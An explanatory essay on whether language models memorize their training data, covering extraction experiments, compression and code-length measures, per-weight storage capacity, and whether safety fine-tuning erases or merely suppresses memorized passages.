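# Do language models store their training data, and does safety fine-tuning remove it?

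## What does it mean for a language model to store a text?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, including web pages, books and code, adjusting it to improve its predictions. Most models that the public uses then go through further training, which makes them helpful and leads them to decline some requests. People disagree about whether some of the original writing remains in the model and, if so, whether the further training removes it.

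The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* sets out two views of what a model holds. One is that it holds only statistical patterns, and Google told the Office that no copy of the training data is present in the model. The other is that it holds copies of works from its training data, and publishers pointed the Office to models that produce such works nearly word for word. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a pattern can be general or specific. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives an example of each: every frame of 4K video is 3,840 pixels wide, and the word "regarded" follows the word "widely" near the start of a Douglas Adams novel. A model that holds enough facts about which word follows which in that novel holds the novel. Whether a model stores a text therefore depends on how specific its patterns are,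 and the answer can differ from one text to the next.

### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed calculation that combines them with the tokens so far to give a probability for every possible next token. After "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", a good model should put much of its probability on "foolishness".

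Pretraining is the long stage that gives the weights their values. The training program takes a passage, compares the model's prediction at each position with the actual token, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". Training on a sentence from another book, about there being few sights sadder than a ruined book, shifts the same prediction toward "sights". Over billions of passages, the weights settle on values that predict most of them reasonably well. The model can also learn details specific to one passage, because a model that can finish Austen's sentence exactly scores better on it than one that only knows English well. The result of pretraining, before any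 training to follow instructions or refuse requests, is called a base model.

Pretraining lowers a model's cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in a text, averaged over all the tokens. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, their losses are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, and the average is 1.75 bits per token.

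- The probability of the whole text is the product of the four, 1/128.
- Its cost is 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 bits, which equals −log₂(1/128). This total is the text's code length, and a technique called arithmetic coding can write the text down in very nearly that many bits.
- The average cost is 7/4 = 1.75 bits per token.
- The perplexity is two to the power of that average, 2^1.75, or about 3.4. On average the model was as unsure as if it had to pick among 3.4 equally likely tokens.

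Small differences in bits per token become enormous differences in probability over a passage. At 1.75 bits per token, a run of fifty tokens has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁷, so nobody will ever see the model produce it by chance. If the model instead gives each token a probability of 0.99, the whole run totals less than one bit, and the model produces it intact about three times in five.

### Where the text is

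A language model's probabilities show whether it has stored a text. After the opening words of a memorized text, the next original token is far more probable than any alternative, and the same holds for the token after it. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe memorized text as a sharply peaked distribution, like a loaded die that lands on 3 ninety-five times in a hundred. The model contains no file of *Pride and Prejudice* that one could open. Any one weight may contribute to predictions about many texts, and Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that no index lists what the weights contain or where.

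Lemley and Cooper's example is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, in a version that had not been turned into a chatbot. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated nearly the entire 304-page book, with a 99.2% match to the original. The procedure involved no randomness, so the same prompt produced the same text each time. Most products do pick each token at random according to its probability, which changes the output from run to run but doesn't change the weights. Lemley and Cooper then tried a similar procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, and got fluent hard-boiled narration that was not Kadrey's text. So it makes little sense to ask whether a model stores its training data without naming a text.

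If a model outputs a whole novel when prompted with a few words from the first page, I think the rest of the text has to come from the weights, because the prompt doesn't contain the other three hundred pages. One objection is that an output proves nothing about the weights, since the right prompt can produce any text. The economist Tyler Cowen illustrated this with a toothpick: if you measure it precisely enough and convert the result into letters, you can find today's newspaper in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that in such a case the measuring instructions, unlike a short prompt, contain the text.

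### Memorization, extraction and recitation

A model has memorized a specific training text if someone could reconstruct that text from its weights, exactly or nearly so, by any means. Extraction is getting the model to output a memorized text. Recitation is any output that reproduces a long stretch of training text, whether or not the user was trying to get it. Cooper and Grimmelmann call recitation "regurgitation", and they acknowledge that usage in the field is still changing. The computer scientist A. Feder Cooper has done much to settle what these terms mean, most recently in a methodological critique, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026).

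Successful extraction is therefore strong evidence of memorization if the passage is long and distinctive enough, but failed extraction is only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized the passage. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how probable Llama 3.1 70B makes 50-token passages from books, and compared these probabilities with those of passages from similar documents outside its training data. Depending on the book, a passage stood out from the unseen text once its probability passed a threshold between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Even just above the higher threshold, a passage would take roughly 10²¹ attempts to appear once, so the weights can store a passage that no user will ever see. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare such cases to the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE, which held their text for centuries before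 anyone could read it.

Training also leaves behind more than exact wording. A model can retain facts from a book without its sentences, and it can have general skills, such as grammar or a feel for detective fiction, that come from no single book. In the *Sandman Slim* experiment, the model failed to reproduce the text but gave the hero's name, James Stark, which was not in the prompt. Conversely, *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) describes sequences that a model can reproduce perfectly without having stored them, because they follow a template with one sensible continuation, such as a chapter index or a run of increasing numbers. Further training may therefore remove a book's wording but leave its plot. *Position* (2026), a paper on loose uses of the term "machine unlearning", warns that making particular strings improbable can leave paraphrased knowledge and derived abilities in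 place.

### What follows pretraining

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Safety fine-tuning is further training that turns it into an assistant. Here, an "aligned model" means any model that has had this training, even if it still has faults.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token objective as before but trains the model on different text. Developers collect example requests with the answers they want, including refusals, and train the model to make those answers more probable.

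In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict their choices, and training then shifts the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. A penalty usually limits how far the language model moves from its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but needs no second model to score answers. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using the starting model as a reference.

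Pretraining often takes orders of magnitude more data and computing than these later stages, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. That gives some reason to doubt that the later stages overwrite everything pretraining stored in the weights, though a small change to them could still destroy something fragile.

Commercial products add filters, which don't change the model's weights. A filter may reject a prompt before it reaches the model, or check the output against a database of copyrighted works. Google Books works in a roughly similar way. Google holds complete scans, but permanently withholds one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten from its search results. When a chatbot stops reciting a song, a filter may be the only reason. The cleanest experiments therefore use models whose weights researchers can download and run without these filters.

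### Erased, suppressed, or reached by other inputs

Suppose a base model has memorized a passage, but after safety fine-tuning it no longer recites the passage on request, and no filter is blocking its output. Three explanations are possible.

Fine-tuning may have erased the text from the weights. To judge this, we compare the model with one that never trained on the text. *Position* defines true unlearning by the same comparison. A model that never trained on the text might still give it some probability, since other documents may quote it or contain the same information.

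Or the training may have suppressed the text, so that it remains in the weights but the model is unlikely to output it, even when prompted with its opening words. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a similar distinction between removal, which acts on a model's parameters, and suppression, which acts on its outputs.

Fine-tuning may also leave the text intact and change only which inputs make the model produce it. The model might then refuse or give a summary when asked for chapter one, but still produce the chapter's second sentence when given the first without chat formatting.

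These explanations predict different results. The prefix test in the table gives a model the opening of a training passage as bare text and checks whether the model continues with the original words.

| Test | Erased | Suppressed | Reached by other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix test | No better than a model that never saw the text | Mostly fails | Succeeds about as often as in the base model |
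| Code length of the passage as bare text | Same as in a model that never saw it | Longer than in the base model, possibly still shorter than without the training | Nearly unchanged |
| Unusual prompts, same weights | Nothing comes back | Little comes back | Recitation comes back |
| Brief further training on other material | Nothing comes back | Recitation can come back quickly | Recitation can come back, even on plain requests |

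Some tests give stronger evidence than others. If a model that had stopped reciting a passage recites it again with its weights unchanged, the passage was not erased. If the model recites it again only after more training, this is evidence that the passage was still stored only if the new training data did not contain it. Otherwise, the model may have relearned it. Erasure is the hardest to establish, because a better prompt might have worked where others failed. The answer may also differ between texts and between stages of training.

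A single fine-tuning run can first suppress something a model has learned and later erase it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar in which, in one setting, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six. The share of dropped expansions in the output fell quickly from one half to almost zero. The models could still interpret a dropped expansion in their input and predict correctly from it for orders of magnitude longer, but they eventually lost that ability too. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, roughly doubled the time to suppression and quadrupled the time to the deeper loss. This suggests that a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate should suppress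 much more than it erases. The experiment tested only grammar rules and supervised fine-tuning. A follow-up with a model of two languages gave similar results, but neither experiment tested memorized passages.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They then put both their model and the original through the rest of a full, real training recipe, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and two rounds of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Before these stages, a single exposure had reduced the bits needed to encode a previously unseen document by about 0.03 per token on average, relative to its partner. Afterwards, 89% of that average effect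 remained. This counts against wholesale erasure and against any broad suppression of training text in its bare form. But a trace of 0.03 bits per token is much too faint to support recitation, so the result leaves open what the same recipe does to a passage that the base model could recite in full.

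## Does learning to predict the next token compress the training corpus?

A trained language model makes it possible to write its training corpus in far fewer bits, but most of those bits go into a separate file and not into the weights. The model can compress the corpus because pretraining lowers its loss, and a lower loss means a shorter code length. People who think that language models store their training data often conclude from this that the weights must be a compressed copy of the corpus, and only that last step is wrong.

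### From predictions to a shorter file

A compressor saves space by giving common texts short codes and rare texts long ones. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that if texts come from a source with known probabilities, no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the source's entropy. Entropy is the average of −log₂ p over texts from the source, where p is a text's probability. An ideal code therefore uses −log₂ p bits for each text.

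Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, comes within two bits of this ideal for a text of any length. It assigns each text a slice of the number line between 0 and 1, with a width equal to the text's probability. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through the example of the string "AIXI", in an alphabet of only A, I and X.

1. For the first letter, the model gives A a probability of 0.45, I 0.30 and X 0.25. The encoder divides the line in those proportions. The letter is A, so the encoder keeps the slice from 0 to 0.45.
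2. After an A, the model gives A 0.2, I 0.6 and X 0.2. The encoder divides its slice in the new proportions and keeps the share belonging to I, from 0.09 to 0.36.
3. The X and the last I narrow the slice to about 0.322 to 0.341.
4. The encoder now writes down a number inside that slice in binary, where each digit halves the remaining range: 0 means the lower half and 1 the upper. The digits 0101010 leave the range from 0.328 to 0.336, which lies wholly inside the slice.

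The final slice is 0.019 wide, the product of the four probabilities, and −log₂ 0.019 is about 5.7 bits. The encoder rounds this up to six and adds one, so the file is seven bits long. It does this once per text rather than once per letter, so the overhead hardly matters for a long document.

The decoder runs the same model to reverse the encoding. The number lies between 0 and 0.45, so the first letter is A. Within that range, the number lies in the share for I, so the second letter is I, and so on. Bad predictions make the file longer, but the decoder still recovers every letter exactly. This file, the residual code, holds the information that the model's predictions didn't supply.

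Since the code length is the sum of the losses on the tokens, training a model to predict the next token is the same as training it to compress. Any compressor can also serve as a predictor. If gzip, the common file compressor, produces a shorter file when "e" follows a text than when "q" does, "e" counts as the more probable letter. Delétang and colleagues generated text from gzip this way and got gibberish.

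This procedure works even on text the model has never seen. The code length measures how well a set of predictions fits a text, wherever the predictions came from.

### What language models can compress

Delétang and colleagues tested this on one gigabyte each of English Wikipedia, greyscale patches of ImageNet photographs, and speech from audiobooks. Their main compressors were two language models with fixed weights, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 2. These models read only text, so the researchers converted each byte of image or sound into a text character and added any bit lost in the conversion to the compressed file. They also trained some very small models on a tenth of the Wikipedia data. The neural models worked on chunks of 2,048 bytes, while the conventional compressors in the table had the whole file. The table gives each compressed size as a percentage of the original.

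| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small model, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
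| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The abstract reports slightly better compression rates for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. On both sets of figures, Chinchilla beat the compressors designed for those formats.

The images and speech are the most telling part of the experiment because Chinchilla had trained on text, so its weights very probably didn't hold those photographs or recordings. It still halved the size of the images and cut the speech by about four fifths. Much of the saving must have come from regularities in the chunk itself, and the compression rate did improve as the model read further into a chunk. Something similar happens with ordinary prose. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) measured how many bits per symbol several open models need as they see more of the preceding text, and found that the number was still falling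 well past a thousand symbols, with no sign of a plateau. The model receives that preceding text as input, so it doesn't have to be in the weights.

The Wikipedia result is harder to interpret because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. Its 8.3% compression rate may reflect memory as well as general skill, and the rate alone can't separate the two. When prompted with nearly 2,000 bytes of an article on the House of Lords, Chinchilla 70B generated three different continuations of a hundred bytes each. All three were fluent and on topic, but none matched the article's actual text. Three random samples from one article are thin evidence, but they suggest that a model with a good compression rate will usually generate plausible text rather than the original.

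The last column of the table counts the weights as part of the compressed file. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, or 140 times the data it was compressing. The small model does best by this measure. Delétang and colleagues found that each dataset has a best model size, beyond which extra weights add more to the compressed file than they save. They estimate that models as large as Chinchilla would need to compress terabytes of data to make up for their size. Pretraining corpora are that large, so the comparison has to be redone for them, which requires deciding how to count the weights toward the compressed size.

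### Two ways to pay for the weights

A two-part code sends the weights first and the residual code second. For weights θ and data x, its length is

L(θ) − log₂ p_θ(x),

where L(θ) is the number of bits needed to write the weights down. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, showed how expensive this can be. In their setting the receiver already has a set of images and needs only the labels, such as which of ten objects each picture shows. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, simply listing the labels takes 166,000 bits. A network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, which is about 200 times as much, before it has labelled a single picture.

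A prequential code never sends the weights. It works as follows:

1. The sender and the receiver agree on a network design, a training procedure and a random seed, so both start with the same untrained network.
2. The sender encodes the first batch of data using that network's predictions, which are no better than guesses.
3. The receiver decodes the batch. Both sides then train on it and, since they follow the same procedure, arrive at the same weights.
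4. The sender encodes the next batch with the improved network, and the two sides repeat the cycle until the data runs out.

If θ_t is the weights after t batches, the total length is the sum of −log₂ p_θ_t(batch t+1) over all the batches. Using this code, Blier and Ollivier sent the CIFAR-10 labels in 45,300 bits, 27% of the length of the plain list. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they needed 4,100 bits instead of 199,000. The networks correctly labelled 93.3% of test images for CIFAR-10 and 99.5% for MNIST. So a network with millions of weights can be part of a short description of the data, and the raw size of the weights is a poor measure of how much information they contain.

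Pretraining a language model comes very close to running this code. The training program computes the loss on each batch before it adjusts the weights, and Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that the total code length is the area under the training loss curve. Anyone with the training script and a file of that length could rebuild the corpus exactly. In this sense, pretraining literally compresses its corpus.

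### What the weights cannot rebuild alone

Under a two-part code, the receiver rebuilds the corpus from the weights and the residual code together. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) compares the size of Llama 3 70B with that of its training data. The data is about 15 trillion tokens, and each takes 17 bits to write down without a model, so the raw corpus is 255 trillion bits, or 32 terabytes. The weights are 1.1 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes. The paper prints both totals a million times too large, which doesn't change their ratio.

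Suppose, for illustration, that the trained model needs 2.5 bits per token. The residual code is then 37.5 trillion bits, or 4.7 terabytes. Together, the weights and residual code take up about 15% as much space as the raw corpus, which is strong compression. But the residual code makes up 97% of that total, and without it the receiver can only use the weights to work out which texts were likely.

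The prequential code supports the inference from compression to storage even less, because its decoder never uses the final weights. It decodes each batch with the weights from just before the model trained on that batch. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, stress that this is a code for the data, not the parameters. The code's length also doesn't reflect forgetting. Qiu and colleagues note that when a code is built from a training run, the model may gradually lose what it learned early, but the code can only get longer. A corpus could therefore have a very short prequential code even if the finished model could recite none of it.

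A short prequential code shows that the model generalises. In a single pass over the data, the program scores each batch before the model trains on it, so a low loss must come from regularities shared with other texts. This holds only if the texts are new. If a corpus contains the same press release forty times, the model has already trained on it by the second copy, and a low loss may be due to memorisation. Repeated passes cause the same problem for the whole corpus. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several passes over 100 million tokens and calculated an upper bound on its loss on new text. The training loss kept falling, but the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose as the model learned more information specific to the training set.

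A network can also store data without compressing it. Researchers have trained image networks to 100% accuracy on randomly assigned labels, and Blier and Ollivier prove that, whatever code is used, the chance of shortening such labels by more than about ten bits is below one in a thousand. When a network reproduces the labels perfectly, the residual code is empty, so the weights must hold the labels in full. Since Chinchilla compressed photographs without storing them, neither storage nor compression implies the other.

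### Structure and randomness in a corpus

The random labels suggest a way to ask what a model ought to take from its training data. Some of the information in a corpus is regular enough to help with other texts, and some is particular to one text and useless elsewhere. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give this split a precise form. For a random dataset X and a limit T on computing time, they look for the program P that minimises

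|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

the length of the program plus the expected length of the residual code. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that an observer with that much computing power can extract. The expected residual code is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer. In a configuration file with a randomly generated password, the layout counts as structure and the password as randomness. In a novel, one would expect grammar, genre and much of the plot's logic to fall on the structured side, while the author's choice between two equally good words falls mostly on the random side.

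Finzi and colleagues estimated how much of the information in web text, chess games and small images is structure and how much is random, using models with up to 160 million weights. Over 99% of the information in the images was random. Text had the most structure of the three, but even there it was a tiny fraction of the total. If a model learned only structure, its weights would hold very little of what makes one document different from another.

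One common estimate of how much information a model has absorbed from its training data takes the prequential code length and subtracts the code length of the same data under the final weights. On a graph of the training loss, this is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Blier and Ollivier interpret it as the information that the weights contain about the data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) used this estimate to argue that the information grows more slowly than the training set, which would mean that the weights contain less information per document, on average, as corpora grow.

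The estimate is a heuristic because both code lengths are upper bounds on the quantities they stand for, and the difference between two upper bounds need not bound the difference between those quantities. Yang and colleagues have since proved that the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, but their proof applies to networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. A language model trained for one pass over trillions of tokens fits its data far less closely.

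Qiu and colleagues offer a stricter measurement, called requential coding. A "student" model generates candidate training examples from its own predictions, and a "teacher" model, which has trained on real data, selects the one the student trains on. The code records only these selections. Each selection takes about as many bits as the divergence between the two models' predictions, which is close to zero when the predictions are similar, because almost any candidate will then do. A receiver who has the untrained student and the list of selections can rebuild the trained student exactly, without the teacher or the real data.

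For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio, the list came to roughly one bit per weight, or about a twentieth of a bit per token of real text. The text itself takes more than one bit per token. The students predicted real text nearly as well as their teachers, so most of a language model's skill fits into a description much too short to contain the corpus.

The short description applies to the student, which learned from synthetic text. The teacher was trained on the real documents and may store passages that the student never learned. The measurement therefore shows that good prediction doesn't require storing the corpus, but leaves open whether ordinary training stores parts of it.

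All of these figures are also averages over a corpus, so they can hide a few extreme cases. At 2.5 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens has a residual code of 250,000 bits, less than a millionth of the bits in Llama 3 70B's weights. A model could store that novel and many others word for word without noticeably changing the totals.

### Is the model a lossy copy?

Even if the weights can't rebuild the corpus exactly, they might still be a lossy copy of it, just as a JPEG or an MP3 discards detail and still counts as a copy. Two groups of researchers defend something like this view.

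Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that training a language model is lossy compression. They use the information bottleneck, a theory of what a good summary keeps. A model turns the text so far, X, into internal activations, Z, which it uses to predict the text to come, Y. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits the activations hold about X, and I(Y;Z) is the number they hold about Y. An ideal summary keeps only the information about X that helps predict Y.

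The researchers estimated both quantities at successive points in the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, using 10,000 samples of web text. At first the activations gained information about the continuation. Then, for most of training, they lost information about the input and approached the theoretical optimum. The 1-billion-weight version never went through this second phase. Across 47 open models, those nearer the optimum tended to score higher on standard benchmarks (correlation 0.52). Training after pretraining could add information about which answers people prefer while hardly changing how much the activations retained about the input.

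This is good evidence that models learn to ignore useless detail in what they are reading. But the evidence comes from the activations, and stored training data would be in the weights. The estimates also mostly cover single tokens and runs of up to four, so they couldn't detect a memorized page. Yang and colleagues cite a construction in which a network memorizes the right answer for every training example and still counts as highly compressed by the classical bottleneck measure, because that measure ignores how the network itself depends on its training data. A model could pass Conklin and colleagues' test whether its weights store a large amount of training text or none.

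Franceschelli and colleagues describe training as compression, the weights as the compressed file, running the model as decompression, and the prompt as the key that selects what to decompress. They support this with Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which he invented to be grammatical and meaningless. A model that had learned only English should give it a very low probability. After "Colorless", Llama 3 70B gave "green" a probability of 0.2, against 0.003 for "red" or "blue". It gave each of the remaining words more than 0.9, so those three words together take less than half a bit to encode. They conclude that the sentence must be in the weights. But it is one of the most quoted sentences in linguistics, so it is little evidence about whether the weights also store an ordinary web page that appeared once.

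They also give a theoretical argument. The information bottleneck keeps the part of the input that is relevant to the target, and in self-supervised training the target is roughly the input itself, so the model must keep a compressed version of the input. This step is weak because the target in next-token prediction is the next token, which is not part of the input so far, and because the bottleneck again compresses an activation, not the weights.

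Whether "lossy copy of the corpus" is a fair description depends on what the model outputs. Opening a JPEG shows the original photograph, somewhat blurred, and the same is true of every other JPEG in the folder. Chinchilla's continuations of the House of Lords article were different sentences in the style of an encyclopedia, with different claims about the law, rather than blurred versions of the original. Llama 3.1 70B, in contrast, reproduced *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost without error. Franceschelli and colleagues allow for this difference by saying that training compresses different texts with different degrees of loss. But "copy" describes only some of the texts, and not the corpus as a whole, when the loss for most texts is so great that the model outputs nothing recognisable from them.

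Lemley and Cooper also hold, correctly, that "store" and "compression" are more than metaphors here, because the weights encode information about the training data. They add that better prediction corresponds to a more efficient representation of the data in the weights, which conflates two effects. Better prediction shortens the residual code, but whether it also puts a given text into the weights depends on the text. Lemley and Cooper themselves say that little is known about how models store specific information.

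### The residual code of a single text

The useful measure is therefore a text's residual code, the number of bits someone with the weights would still need to rebuild the text. If that number is close to zero, the weights and perhaps a short prompt are enough, as with *Harry Potter*. If it is about the same for a model that never saw the text, the weights hold nothing specific to that text.

Some passages are only partly stored in the weights. For the memorized 50-token book passages with a probability of only about 10⁻²¹, the residual code is 70 bits, or 1.4 bits per token. Those 70 bits have to come from outside the weights, either from a 70-bit file or from someone who picks the right continuation out of 10²¹ attempts. Nobody can extract such a passage without already knowing a good deal about it.

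A model can give a text a short residual code without having stored it if the text is predictable, like a run of increasing numbers. The evidence for storage is the number of bits that training on the text saved beyond what general skill would have saved. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) uses compression to measure these extra bits and estimate how many each weight can hold.

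## How much text can the weights hold, and why would training put any there?

In experiments on small networks, each weight can hold roughly 0.8 to 4 bits of specific data. Anywhere in that range, a large model has room for less than 1% of its training corpus, which is still hundreds of thousands of whole books. Training uses some of that room for particular texts because memorizing a repeated text lowers the loss each time it appears, and because a model may have to remember some rare cases to predict them.

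### Separating memorization from general skill

To count the bits that come from one particular text, John Morris and colleagues, in *How much do language models memorize?*, split what a model knows about the text into two parts. Generalisation is knowledge of how such texts work in general. Unintended memorization is knowledge specific to this text, and they measure it against a reference model that stands in for the general knowledge:

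unintended memorization of x = −log₂ p_ref(x) − (−log₂ max{p_ref(x), p_model(x)})

The first term is the text's code length with the reference model alone. The second is its code length when the encoder can use either the reference model or the trained model, whichever predicts the text better.

A 50-token passage might take 850 bits to encode as a plain list of tokens, 120 bits with the reference model and 50 bits with the trained model. The trained model shortens the encoding by 800 bits. Of these, 730 are generalisation, because the reference model removes them too, and the other 70 are unintended memorization. If the trained model needed 130 bits, the unintended memorization would be zero, because the reference model needs only 120.

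The measured amount of unintended memorization depends on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a larger collection that contained the same passages, so anything both models had memorized counts as generalization. The measure is in bits, so a model can have some unintended memorization of a text that nobody could reconstruct from its weights.

### Filling small networks with random tokens

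Random sequences contain no general patterns to learn, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Morris and colleagues built sequences of 64 tokens, picking each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. They trained GPT-style networks with 100,000 to 20 million weights on datasets of different sizes and measured how many bits each network had memorized.

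Networks completely memorized datasets that were small enough. As the datasets grew, the total amount they memorized rose to a ceiling, which is the network's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per weight for networks trained with 16-bit numbers (bf16), and the headline figure of about 3.6 comes from a line fitted through the results. With 32-bit numbers (fp32), the average was 3.83, so doubling the number of bits used to store each weight increased capacity by only 9%.

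These figures are lower bounds, since a better training procedure might store more. But the training was already very long, at a million steps of 2,048 sequences each. Even in a dataset of eight million sequences, the network saw each one about 250 times. The same research included models of up to 1.5 billion weights, but those were trained on real text and used for a different test, of how well one can tell training texts from unseen ones.

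### Why the figure varies

Other experiments have produced lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) had networks memorize random labels. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used biographies of invented people, and *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) used random facts in the form (subject, relation, object).

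| Study | What the network had to store | Exposures to each item | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of 64 tokens | Hundreds or more | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Up to 40,000 | 2.0 to 2.2 on larger datasets |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts from biographies | 1,000 | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts from biographies | 100 | 1 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per example | Up to 5,000 | 0.8 |

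Song and Ye's figure is low partly because of what they counted. Each of their examples was four random tokens followed by one random label out of 115, and they counted only the label, at 6.8 bits. To recall the label, a network must also tell that example apart from thousands of others, and their figure leaves out the capacity used for this.

Their training procedure also worked against memorization. It switched off a random fifth of certain activations at each step (dropout), pulled the weights strongly toward zero (weight decay), and stopped when the loss had not improved for 100 passes. The networks had only about 5,500 to 21,000 weights. Song and Ye did not measure how much each of these choices lowered the figure, and they describe it as the amount their procedure stored, not the most the architecture could store.

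Capacity also depends on how often the model sees each fact in training, as the two rows for Allen-Zhu and Li show. In another of their experiments, seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, and the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. It fell only by a factor of two when every useful text began with a marker, much as a web page carries its domain name. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li measured stored facts rather than wording, since most of their biographies changed phrasing from one exposure to the next.

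Basareh and colleagues dispute the idea that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights. They attribute earlier findings of proportional growth to too little training and tuning. They looked for the narrowest one-layer network that could memorize a given number of facts, up to 49,920, and found that the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies did, the width had to grow much faster.

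The logarithmic law counts only the weights outside the table that gives each token its own list of numbers, so it doesn't show that capacity per weight has no ceiling. In the largest case, the facts contain about 700,000 bits and the network outside the table has 4,617 weights. Storing the facts there would take about 150 bits per weight, far more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the table, which makes up 99% of the network. When Basareh and colleagues counted every weight, they got the 2.0 to 2.2 bits per weight listed in the table above, with signs of levelling off. Their vocabulary also grew with the number of facts, unlike a language model's, which is fixed.

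A method can also miss what a network has partly learned. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports the capacity of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for fine-tuning a finished model. An adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B stored at least 2.00 bits per weight. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the method measured zero storage with the largest dataset because no training sequence's code length had fallen below 704 bits, the length of a sequence written out as a plain list. Yet training had cut the code length of unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840.

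### Room for books, but not for the corpus

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model the size of Llama 3 70B can hold 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. At the 2.5 bits per token assumed earlier, Llama 3's training corpus takes up 37.5 trillion bits, so the weights can hold about 0.7% of it. They could also hold about a million books of 250,000 bits each instead.

| Bits per weight | Capacity of 70 billion weights | Share of the corpus that fits | Books that fit |
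|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 56 billion bits | 0.15% | 224,000 |
| 2 | 140 billion bits | 0.37% | 560,000 |
| 3.6 | 252 billion bits | 0.67% | 1,008,000 |

The last column is an upper limit, because it assumes that the weights store only books. A working model's weights have to store grammar, facts and everything else the model uses to predict text. Training also repeats most documents far fewer times than the capacity experiments repeated their random sequences.

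The calculation also extends the 3.6 figure to a model of 70 billion weights, at least 3,500 times larger than any network used to estimate it. Some indirect evidence supports extending it only part of the way, to 1.5 billion weights. Morris and colleagues used their capacity estimate to predict how well a simple loss-based test would separate training texts from unseen ones in a model of that size. For three dataset sizes they predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing, and observed 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

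The conclusion about the corpus doesn't depend on extrapolation. Even if all 16 bits of every weight stored text, the model would hold 1.1 trillion bits, or 3% of what the corpus needs. The conclusion about books is less certain, but even if the true capacity were a hundredth of 3.6 bits per weight, the model would still have room for ten thousand books.

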